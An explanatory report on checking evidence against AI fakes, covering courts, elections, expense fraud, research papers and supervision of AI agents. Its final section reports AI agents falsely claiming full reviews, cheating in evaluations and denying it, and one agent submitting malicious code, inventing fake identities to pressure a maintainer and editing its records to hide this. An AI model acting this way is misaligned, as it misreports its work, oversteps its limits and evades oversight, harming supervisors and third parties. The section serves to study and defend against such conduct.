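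The same experiment weakens one argument for the draft rule, Capra's expectation that judges will be better than jurors at spotting deepfakes, partly because they see more of them. Legal training gave Wang's participants no advantage, and the survey suggests that very few federal judges have had any practice. A jury also has one advantage, because averaging several people's separate judgements of a recording is more accurate than relying on one person. Jurors lose some of that benefit by deliberating together, but a judge sitting alone has none of it.

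The case for the draft therefore has to rest on the higher standard of proof, not on judges being better at spotting fakes. That standard makes the proponent offer stronger evidence than a witness who recognises the item.

### Which media the draft would help with

Cheng expects trust to adjust, and the evidence suggests it has adjusted unevenly. Wang's participants trusted images and voices too much and were too suspicious of video and text. If that pattern holds, each of the draft rule's two steps would help with different media.

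The second step guards against a court accepting a fake, so it matters most for photographs and voices. Voice is the clearest case because courts routinely accept a recording on the word of someone who recognises the speaker, and a cloned voice can fool that person. Under the draft, the proponent would have to add evidence such as the original voicemail and the phone company's record of the call.

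The first step guards against baseless challenges, so it matters most for video and text. But it only decides whether the judge has to investigate, and doesn't stop a lawyer from telling the jury that a video might be fake. Amyda's lawyer did this at trial. Audrey Mitchell, writing as a law student for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a case in which the court let the defence question an agent about AI manipulation even though the defence could offer no support for the theory.

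Judges can already restrict unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence hadn't connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court undid a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The draft note cites both cases, which may encourage more judges to restrict such claims.

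The table shows what each side could realistically bring under the draft.

| Medium | What a challenger could show first | What an honest proponent could then show |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Weather or shadows that contradict the claimed date | The phone itself, with the pictures taken just before and after |
| Video | A second recording that differs | The camera system's original file, and the person who retrieved it |
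| Voice message | A call list without the call | The stored voicemail and the phone company's record |
| Document | The issuer's record of a different amount | Another party's record, such as the bank's |
| Text message | The other person's phone, without the message | The conversation on the sender's own device |

Almost everything in the table comes from outside the item. This makes a challenge difficult, because a good fake leaves few signs in the file and the proponent often holds the device and the original. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), the defendant said that wiretap recordings used against him were fabricated and asked to inspect the capture equipment. The court refused and told him he could make his argument to the jury. If challengers have to produce evidence before a judge will look into a claim, they also need a fair chance to obtain it. The draft covers notice but leaves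 access to the ordinary disclosure rules.

A sworn denial might get round this. If a man testifies that he never left the voicemail, a reasonable jury could believe him, which seems to meet the standard for the first step. Many of the judges surveyed would accept an affidavit. But if a denial is always enough, anyone willing to lie under oath can trigger the second step, and the rule gives honest proponents little protection. The draft rejects a "broad claim" of fakery but does not settle whether a specific denial is enough. This matters a great deal for voice messages, where the supposed speaker's denial is often the only evidence at first.

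The draft would help least with documents and text, because it covers only items fabricated with generative AI. A payslip forged in an ordinary editing program or a chat typed into a look-alike app would still only have to meet the low standard of Rule 901. Two identical false invoices could face different standards if one was made with an image generator and the other with a word processor. The challenger would have to work out which tool was used, and that is usually impossible with a ten-word message.

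The committee deliberately chose the narrower wording. Its earlier advice was that covering all artificial intelligence would include harmless tools, such as software that sharpens security footage. In May it asked the Boston experts to reconsider the question. A rule that applied to any well-supported claim of fabrication, whatever the method, would fit documents and messages better but would also raise the standard for many more ordinary disputes.

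Cheng's approach works better here. Courts have long asked issuers, banks and correspondents whether a document is genuine, and better generators don't make their answers less reliable. The approach runs into trouble when there is nobody to ask or no time to ask.

Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, gives the example of a person who clones a spouse's voice, uses it to fake a threat, and takes the recording to court to request a restraining order. He believes the judge would sign the order every time. Courts often hear such requests urgently, with only one side present, so nobody is there to challenge the recording and Rule 901(c) would have no effect. Refusing the order could leave someone in danger if the threat was real.

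A US consortium on AI and the courts has published a checklist that advises judges to ask where a piece of evidence came from, who had access to it and whether anyone has altered it, and to look for corroboration. A judge who hears a recorded threat could ask to see the recording on the phone that received it, along with the call history, and grant a temporary order until the person accused of making the threat can respond.

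## Judging alleged fakes in an election

A judge who doubts a recording can delay the hearing, order a party to produce the phone it came from, and keep the recording from the jury in the meantime. An editor who receives a damaging recording of a candidate two days before a vote can do none of this. Voters may already have heard it, nobody has to hand over the original file, and no one will rule on its authenticity before the polls open.

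Unlike a judge, an editor can say that nobody knows yet whether the evidence is genuine. But a genuine recording that newspapers confirm a week after the vote is of no use to voters.

### What is possible in a few hours

Newsrooms, platforms and election offices have different powers, but the same order of work suits all three, starting with the quickest checks and the evidence most likely to disappear.

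1. Save the earliest post, with its time and the account's name. The account's other posts may reveal more than the clip does.
2. Contact everyone the clip shows or names, and ask for facts that someone else can confirm, such as where they were that day.
3. Look for the event itself. A broadcaster can say whether it aired a bulletin, and a public speech usually has a second recording.
4. Ask whoever posted the clip for the original file, then run detectors and look for marks.
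5. Publish what the checks found, including what remains uncertain, and update it.

A candidate's denial is weak evidence that a recording is fake. Suppose candidates deny every fake and 80% of genuine recordings. A denial is then 1.25 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine recording, so it raises the chance that a recording is fake from 50% to about 56%. An alibi that a third party confirms is much stronger evidence.

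Detectors come late in the process because a clip that has passed through several apps has usually lost its signed record and much of the detail that voice and video detectors need. Chatbots can't replace detectors. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

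A platform has the best evidence, since it can see which account uploaded a file first and may still have the file as it was uploaded. An election office has neither the upload record nor the original file, but it can correct a false claim about when or how to vote without working out who made it. Many offices lack help with other alleged fakes. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe a wide communication gap between election officials and AI companies, and officials who lack the skills or time to use the tools they have.

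### Two voices, in Slovakia and New Hampshire

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording spread on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist, Monika Tódová. Both immediately denied the conversation had happened, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But the denials came during the 48 hours before the vote, when Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage, so they could not spread as freely as they would have a week earlier. Facebook's ban on manipulated media covered video but not audio at the time. Šimečka's party came second, and nobody has shown that the recording decided the result.

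Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters in the state received a phone call. A cloned voice of Joe Biden told them that "it's important that you save your vote for the November election", according to *Combatting deepfakes* (2024). The state attorney general's office announced the next day that the voice appeared to be artificial. It took about two weeks to trace the calls to a company in Texas, and about five weeks for the political consultant behind them, Steve Kramer, to admit his part. Biden won the primary on write-in votes. A federal regulator fined Kramer $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

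The New Hampshire call was easier to deal with than the Slovak recording, for reasons unrelated to its sound. Voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November, so officials could tell people to ignore the advice even if the voice had been Biden's. Phone network records also led back to the caller. The Slovak recording was presented as a private conversation, so there was no second recording to compare it with, and the only witnesses were the two supposed speakers.

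### Video in 2025 and in the US midterms

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fabricated news bulletin seemed to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The bulletin imitated the national broadcaster, RTÉ, so viewers could expose it by checking RTÉ's own news. Connolly condemned the video, Meta removed it before polling day, and she won easily.

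That same month, the US Senate Republicans' campaign committee published a video in which an AI likeness of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said that "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a reporter, but not on camera. A small label disclosed the use of AI, so nobody had to expose the video as fabricated. The AI-generated delivery could still mislead viewers about his manner.

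AI-made political ads became common in the campaign for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) counted more than 200 AI-made commercials by late October. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, describes one of six ads from the group Citizens for Sanity. It shows a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, announcing in a scene that never took place that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist".

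At least 29 states restrict AI in campaign advertising, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), but most only require a label, and many of the rules apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. A label tells viewers that a video was made with AI, but it doesn't remove the impression the video leaves. In the experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, fabricated videos still influenced viewers who had been warned about them.

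MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report from 28 October, describes two of the covert videos that appeared in the last weeks of the campaign. One imitated a newscast and used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, a former intern of the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown, to make an allegation against him. The other showed a supposed former student of Talarico's confessing to the camera.

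Akbik said the claims attributed to her were completely made up. Hany Farid, a forensics researcher at Dartmouth College, concluded that both videos had probably been generated or altered with AI, though he called the one about Brown fairly low-tech. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the videos had earlier shared material from Storm-1516, a Russian network that targeted Kamala Harris in 2024.

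Linvill's check would work equally well on a flawless video. Viewers had little to judge by in comparison. Groh and colleagues found that people could often recognise a fabricated speech by a president, but few Texans would know the voice of one of Talarico's former students.

The findings came out six days before the vote. X removed the first posts and suspended the accounts, but copies were still online the day before the report, some with hundreds of shares. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which had publicly identified such videos in earlier elections, did not respond to questions. Ferrara points out that a correction may never reach the people who saw the original claim.

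### Leaked documents and invented journalists

Asking the supposed issuer is usually the best way to check a document, but it works much less well for an embarrassing leak, because the issuer would probably deny it whether or not it was real.

Russian operators exploited this in Latin America. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned their ChatGPT accounts. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they had used the chatbot to create fake leaked documents, and that some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Most of the effort went into damaging Ukraine's reputation, but some seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

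The denials challenged individual claims, but the people behind those claims were exposed because they also used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. Exposing them took months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) mentions a report in which the operators claimed to have used a fake official email address in May, more than four months before the disclosure. OpenAI would have found nothing if the operators had run the campaign on a private model.

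An Iranian operation in the same disclosure placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven journalists who did not exist. Editors could have read the articles closely without noticing the fabrication, because the false part was the author. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), stories that Russian or Iranian operators placed in established outlets seem to have reached more people than posts from fake social media accounts. A small outlet can therefore help protect an election by asking new contributors for a verifiable employer or a previous editor's phone number.

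### When a politician calls a genuine recording fake

In 2017 Jim Fouts, a mayor in Michigan, dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. The advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake is known as the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

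Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In two of the experiments, some watched the video and others read a transcript. The researchers then showed some participants an invented response from the politician and others no response. In one invented response, the politician said that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in the other, the politician blamed opponents.

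The table shows the gain in support compared with silence, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that included video. A gain of 0.2 would move a person from the middle of the silent group to about the 58th percentile.

| Politician's claim | Transcript, 2021 | Transcript, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | no significant gain | no significant gain |
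| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | no significant gain | 0.14 |

False claims of fakery helped politicians against written reports but mostly failed against video. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read a transcript and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a claim of fakery. Independents and even supporters of the other party also became less opposed.

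The gap between text and video may be partly due to wording. Participants who saw the video read that it was a deepfake, which accuses someone of making it, while readers of the transcript only had to accept that a story was untrue. It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on fakes. In a further experiment with 2,996 people, the claim that nobody can tell what is true beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead of 0.06 over a plain denial, which politicians could make before deepfakes existed, could have been chance.

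A newer experiment suggests that video no longer protects the public as well against false claims of fakery. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech and suggested that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology.

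This is a large effect, but it isn't a replication of the earlier result, because the study didn't include a group that saw no response. Apologising for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so some of the difference comes from the harm done by confessing. Only about a sixth of the effect came from people coming to believe that the clip was manipulated. The sample was also small, mostly students, and tested in early 2024.

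The headline figures are less worrying than the fact that people were undecided, on average, about a genuine video even after reading its subject's apology for it. They rated the video 4.09 on a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated").

Outside the laboratory, politicians who dismiss real recordings as fake aren't always believed. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a circulating recording of him was AI-generated, but investigations later showed that it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared public reactions to his statement with reactions to a post containing an actual deepfake. People trusted Ardol's statement less and were more uncertain about it. A comparison of two posts isn't conclusive, and Ardol's reputation may have affected reactions more than the recording did.

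Neither team of experimenters tested sound alone, although newsrooms had to judge voice recordings in Slovakia and New Hampshire. Voice may be the easiest medium in which to falsely dismiss a real recording as fake, because a private call rarely has a second recording to check against, and people who have heard of voice cloning can readily attribute the recording to it.

### Changed votes or lasting doubt

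In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has not fundamentally changed political misinformation. They reviewed 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and classified half of them as not deceptive. Some AI content was openly artificial, such as a video in which an Indonesian party had the dead dictator Suharto endorse its candidates (NPR, 2024). Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the remedy for misinformation lies more in institutions than in curbing AI content.

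Other counts from that year also found few AI-generated fakes. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that researchers found only 27 viral AI-generated items across the British, French and EU elections. Of nearly 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the US presidential race, 6% involved generative AI. Most of the misinformation used simpler methods, such as putting a false caption on a real clip.

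These counts are out of date, because campaigns had barely begun to use the technology. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this sum was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the 2026 ads, but the party lost heavily. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico won in Texas despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates.

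The midterms are therefore good evidence that such videos don't decide elections by themselves, at least in a year that favoured the other side. They can't show that the videos had no effect, since nobody knows how Talarico would have done without them. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which fabricated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected them, and fact-checks repaired only part of the damage. Such an effect could matter in a race decided by a few hundred votes.

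The other view is that the lasting damage is doubt about genuine recordings. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts feared both this and deception during the midterm campaign. There is good evidence that the doubt exists. Social media users in 2024 were already more likely to mistake real photographs for AI than the reverse, and by 2026 participants tested by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier tended to reject genuine video. The evidence that false claims of fakery reduce trust in general is much weaker. Neither Schiff's team nor Grohmann's found that a single false claim lowered trust in the media, compared with silence in one study and an apology in the other.

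For anyone checking evidence, doubt about real recordings now looks like a more serious problem than fabricated evidence does. The broadcaster or the person named in a fabricated newscast can disprove it in an afternoon. Proving that a recording is real takes an original file, a second recording or a willing witness, and a candidate who falsely calls a recording fake on the last weekend before the vote only needs the doubt to last until election day. Reporters who record a candidate can prepare by keeping the untouched file, noting who else was in the room, and asking a colleague to record as well.

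## Checking evidence as an auditor, an inspector or a supervisor of AI systems

An expenses clerk or a claims handler usually has a queue of receipts, photographs and written reports to check, with a minute or two for each and no opposing lawyer to point out what looks wrong. A court examines a few items closely, and both sides have a reason to look for flaws.

Overseers have some advantages over a judge. They can choose which items to examine, they deal with the same people repeatedly, and they can set rules before anyone produces the evidence. For example, a company that makes staff pay by company card gets the bank's record of every purchase, so a forged receipt can mislead it only about what staff bought.

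### Expense, insurance and refund claims

AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims, found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. The share rose to 14% that September, according to Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*, and to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that 745 employees at 174 companies submitted 1,471 AI-generated receipts, claiming $148,143, or about $101 per receipt. AppZen's co-founder says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that people keep these claims below the amount their company approves automatically.

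The figures cover only fakes that AppZen's software caught, so they can't show how many got through. They also measure AI's share of the fraud, not the total amount. Before 2025 fakers used templates, and AI may mostly have replaced those. AppZen's co-founder says that fake receipts are still an extremely small share of all receipts.

A survey of 2,000 workers in the US and UK suggests that using AI to fake expense receipts is common. CPA Practice Advisor's *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense* reports that 19% had used AI to invent a purchase, 15% to raise an amount and 6% to replace a lost receipt for something they really bought. These percentages are rough because published accounts differ on which respondents they cover. If a detector flags one of the replacement receipts, it is right that the receipt is fake, but the purchase was real and a call to the shop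 would confirm it.

TechRadar's *Workers are scamming their employers using AI-generated fake expense receipts* quotes an executive at the expenses company SAP Concur telling customers "do not trust your eyes". That advice also protects honest staff, since people often reject genuine receipts on looks alone. The same article reports that the finance company Ramp flagged more than $1 million of fraudulent invoices in 90 days. The two companies' customers differ, but an auditor with little time should probably start with invoices, because one forged invoice can cost far more than a forged receipt.

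Insurers have published less about AI specifically. O'Hanlon's *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused* (2026) reports that the UK insurer stopped a record amount of claims fraud in 2025 and that fraudsters increasingly used AI-generated images and documents. The record could reflect more fraud or better checks. Australian insurers say their defences haven't kept pace with doctored photographs and invented paperwork (Insurance Business, *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together*, 2026). Durkin's *How AI is changing insurance fraud and the ways investigators catch it* (2026) describes criminals who fabricate identities as well as evidence. Phoning the claimant doesn't help in these cases, because the claimant's identity is also fabricated.

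Fake photographs of damaged goods probably get past checks most easily. Tan and colleagues describe customers who allegedly sent AI-altered pictures of rotten or broken goods to get refunds, while the platforms said they could not tell whether AI had made the pictures. A reviewer can check a receipt with its issuer, but a photograph of a bruised melon has no issuer, and the person deciding on the refund never sees the melon. Asking for the goods back would settle most cases, but for a cheap item the postage costs more than the refund.

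### Ten thousand claims and one detector

Suppose a company receives 10,000 expense claims a year and 1% of them are forged. It runs a detector that catches 60% of forged claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, which is better than the free tools performed on receipts edited with AI. The detector flags 60 of the 100 forged claims and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only about one flag in nine is correct, and 40 forgeries go undetected.

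A company that refused every flagged claim would turn away 495 honest claimants to stop 60 forgeries. People who claim often would suffer most. If false alarms are independent, someone who files 20 honest claims a year would have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once.

The flags work better as a list of claims to check with the issuer. If a call costs $10 in staff time and a receipt is worth $101, checking flagged claims recovers about $11 per call, just above the cost. Checking claims at random recovers about $1 per call.

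Random audits therefore lose money on the forgeries they find, but they let the company estimate how many forgeries the detector missed. Suppose the auditor picks 500 of the 9,445 unflagged claims at random and asks each issuer for the date, amount and payee on record. She should find about two forgeries. Two in 500 scales up to an estimate of 38 missed forgeries, close to the true 40.

| Method | Issuers contacted | Forgeries found | What the company learns |
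|---|---|---|---|
| Check every flagged claim | 555 | 60 | How often the flags are right |
| Check 500 unflagged claims at random | 500 | about 2 | How many forgeries the detector misses |

One year's estimate is very rough, since finding two forgeries in a sample of 500 is consistent with anything from about 5 to 136 missed forgeries. Pooling several years would narrow the range. Without the audits, the company would see 60 confirmed forgeries and might conclude that it had caught nearly all of them.

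Random selection also deters forgers who could get past a detector. They can learn the approval limit and keep regenerating a receipt until the detector passes it, but they can't predict which claims the auditor will draw. If the company audits 5% of all claims, someone who forges one receipt a month has a 46% chance of facing an audit on at least one of them within a year, and 71% within two, however good the forgeries are. The draw has to include claims small enough for automatic approval, because forgers aim for those.

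### Research papers

A journal's reviewers see only the numbers and pictures that the researchers chose to submit. Invented numbers probably get past them most easily, because a typed table has no pixels or sound to examine.

Some checks on numbers need only arithmetic. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes two that predate today's AI. The GRIM test looks for averages that are impossible for the number of people studied. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their total must be a whole number, so the average can be 3.45 (69/20) or 3.50 (70/20) but nothing in between. A paper that reports 3.47 contains a mistake or an invented figure. The other tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. It checked roughly 250,000 of them and found at least one inconsistency in about half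 of the papers.

It is not plausible that half of those papers are fraudulent, so an inconsistency justifies asking for the data but not alleging fraud. The tests also miss careful forgeries. If someone has a program invent the whole data file and then calculates the averages from it, the arithmetic will be correct.

Pictures of cells or gels raise the same problem. Software can find a picture copied from another paper or used twice by matching it to the other copy, but a newly generated picture has no other copy to match. The journal can ask for the microscope's original files. There seem to be no reliable figures on how many published research images are AI-generated.

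Better figures exist for papers written by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running programs and editing files. In a 2026 test, nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, and an AI judge checked whether each paper matched the work behind it. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run, so searching the files for a reported number is a poor check. It accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Their software also tests whether the number comes from the right experiment. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so failing this check is weak evidence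 of fabrication.

The figure of 21 also depends on which AI model grades the papers. When a different model graded 30 of them, it passed twice as many as the first model had.

### Footage and satellite images

Investigators of wars, disasters and abuses sort through many clips posted by strangers. Short, silent fake clips are probably the most likely to go undetected, since reviewers and specialised detectors both missed many of the crisis clips in Liang's tests.

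Investigators have had more success examining a clip's context, as they did with the accounts that shared the covert midterm videos. They can also match the skyline in an airstrike clip to a map.

A satellite image can be checked more like an invoice, because it has an issuer. The satellite's operator can confirm whether it photographed that place at that time and supply the original from its archive. The shadows should fit the time of the image, and any picture of the same place taken within minutes by another operator's satellite should show the same clouds.

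An independent satellite image may not be sharp enough to show whether a picture is genuine. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of most land about every five days, but each pixel is 10 metres across. The destruction of a 60-metre warehouse should be visible because the building spans six pixels, whereas a burnt-out car is smaller than one. This check is therefore less likely to catch a forger who adds a few wrecked vehicles to a genuine picture than one who invents a ruined factory. Only a comparison with the satellite operator's original is likely to reveal the added vehicles. There is little evidence on how well people or detectors spot such edits, since most tests have used faces, speech and everyday scenes.

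### When an AI system reports on its own work

Someone who supervises an AI agent mostly reads text the agent wrote, such as progress reports, test results and summaries of its work. Text detectors can't help, because the supervisor already knows a machine wrote the text and needs to find out whether the work it describes was done.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software project or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within the models' working memory, and nobody told the agents to cheat or hide anything. The researchers then compared each agent's final report with a record of the files it had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

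| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents made 775 claims of a full review, but only 366 agents had opened all the files, so at most 47% of the claims were true. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects planted by the researchers about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

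The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews and left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews, and it never left a gap unmentioned without also making one. A supervisor who looks only for false statements would therefore greatly overrate Grok.

Similar failures occur in ordinary use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 user reports of agents misrepresenting what they had done, 10.3% of the total. In one, an agent reported that it had updated all 15 files when it had missed one. People post about failures more than successes, so these reports can't show how often agents misrepresent their work.

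Asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable check either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran five models on hacking exercises with set rules, 475 times each. The models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that the models did not consistently acknowledge these attempts when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been honest misunderstanding of the rules.

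### Fake accounts in a real software project

The most serious documented case occurred in July 2026, when AISI gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it then created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

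The fake accounts, like the invented journalists in the Iranian operation, were fabricated evidence because each implied a person whose opinion counted. The maintainer refused the code anyway. AISI's security staff found out separately, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving their systems. Neither the maintainer nor the security staff relied on what the agent said about itself.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. AISI found no resulting harm, and the test conditions differ from those in which the public uses the models.

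In October AISI (2026) published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the task in a simulation after adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently showed the same mismatch, though for some of them it was much less clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. A sensible answer in an interview is therefore poor evidence of how a model behaved, or will behave, during the task.

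### Records that the system did not write

A separate program can record each command and its result as the agent runs it. This log is better evidence than the agent's report, just as a bank's ledger is better evidence than a receipt. The agent doesn't choose what goes into the log, so it can't add a test that never ran. The log has to be stored where the agent can't edit it, since the agent in AISI's exercise rewrote the activity records it could reach.

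A log also includes what a report leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared logs with final reports in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to omit most details, so this is not dishonest in itself. But reports covered about the same share whether or not a person later had to correct the work, so a supervisor can't use a report's thoroughness to identify the sessions that went wrong. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan.

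A second AI model may miss unsupported claims when it compares the report with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked one such model against human coding of 99 claims, and the model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coding had marked as unsupported by the log. The sample was not representative of all claims, but the result is a good reason to use ordinary software for anything that needs only matching, such as whether the agent opened a file.

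Where judgement is needed, a person can check a random sample, as an auditor does with receipts. If a report makes 40 claims and six are false, checking ten at random against the log gives about an 85% chance of finding at least one false claim. Finding one would justify checking the rest.

A log can show that an agent opened a contract, but not that it understood the contract. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that when a report is wrong, the agent has usually taken a real action but claimed a broader result than the action supports. In one case, an agent ran a program that looks for mistakes in code and kept only the line of output stating that it had checked 236 files in 144 milliseconds. That line shows that the check ran, but not whether it found any mistakes. A supervisor can run the same check again and read the full output.

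Someone also has to search all of the records. After other incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 stored transcripts and found three cases. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, while collecting records for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case from January.
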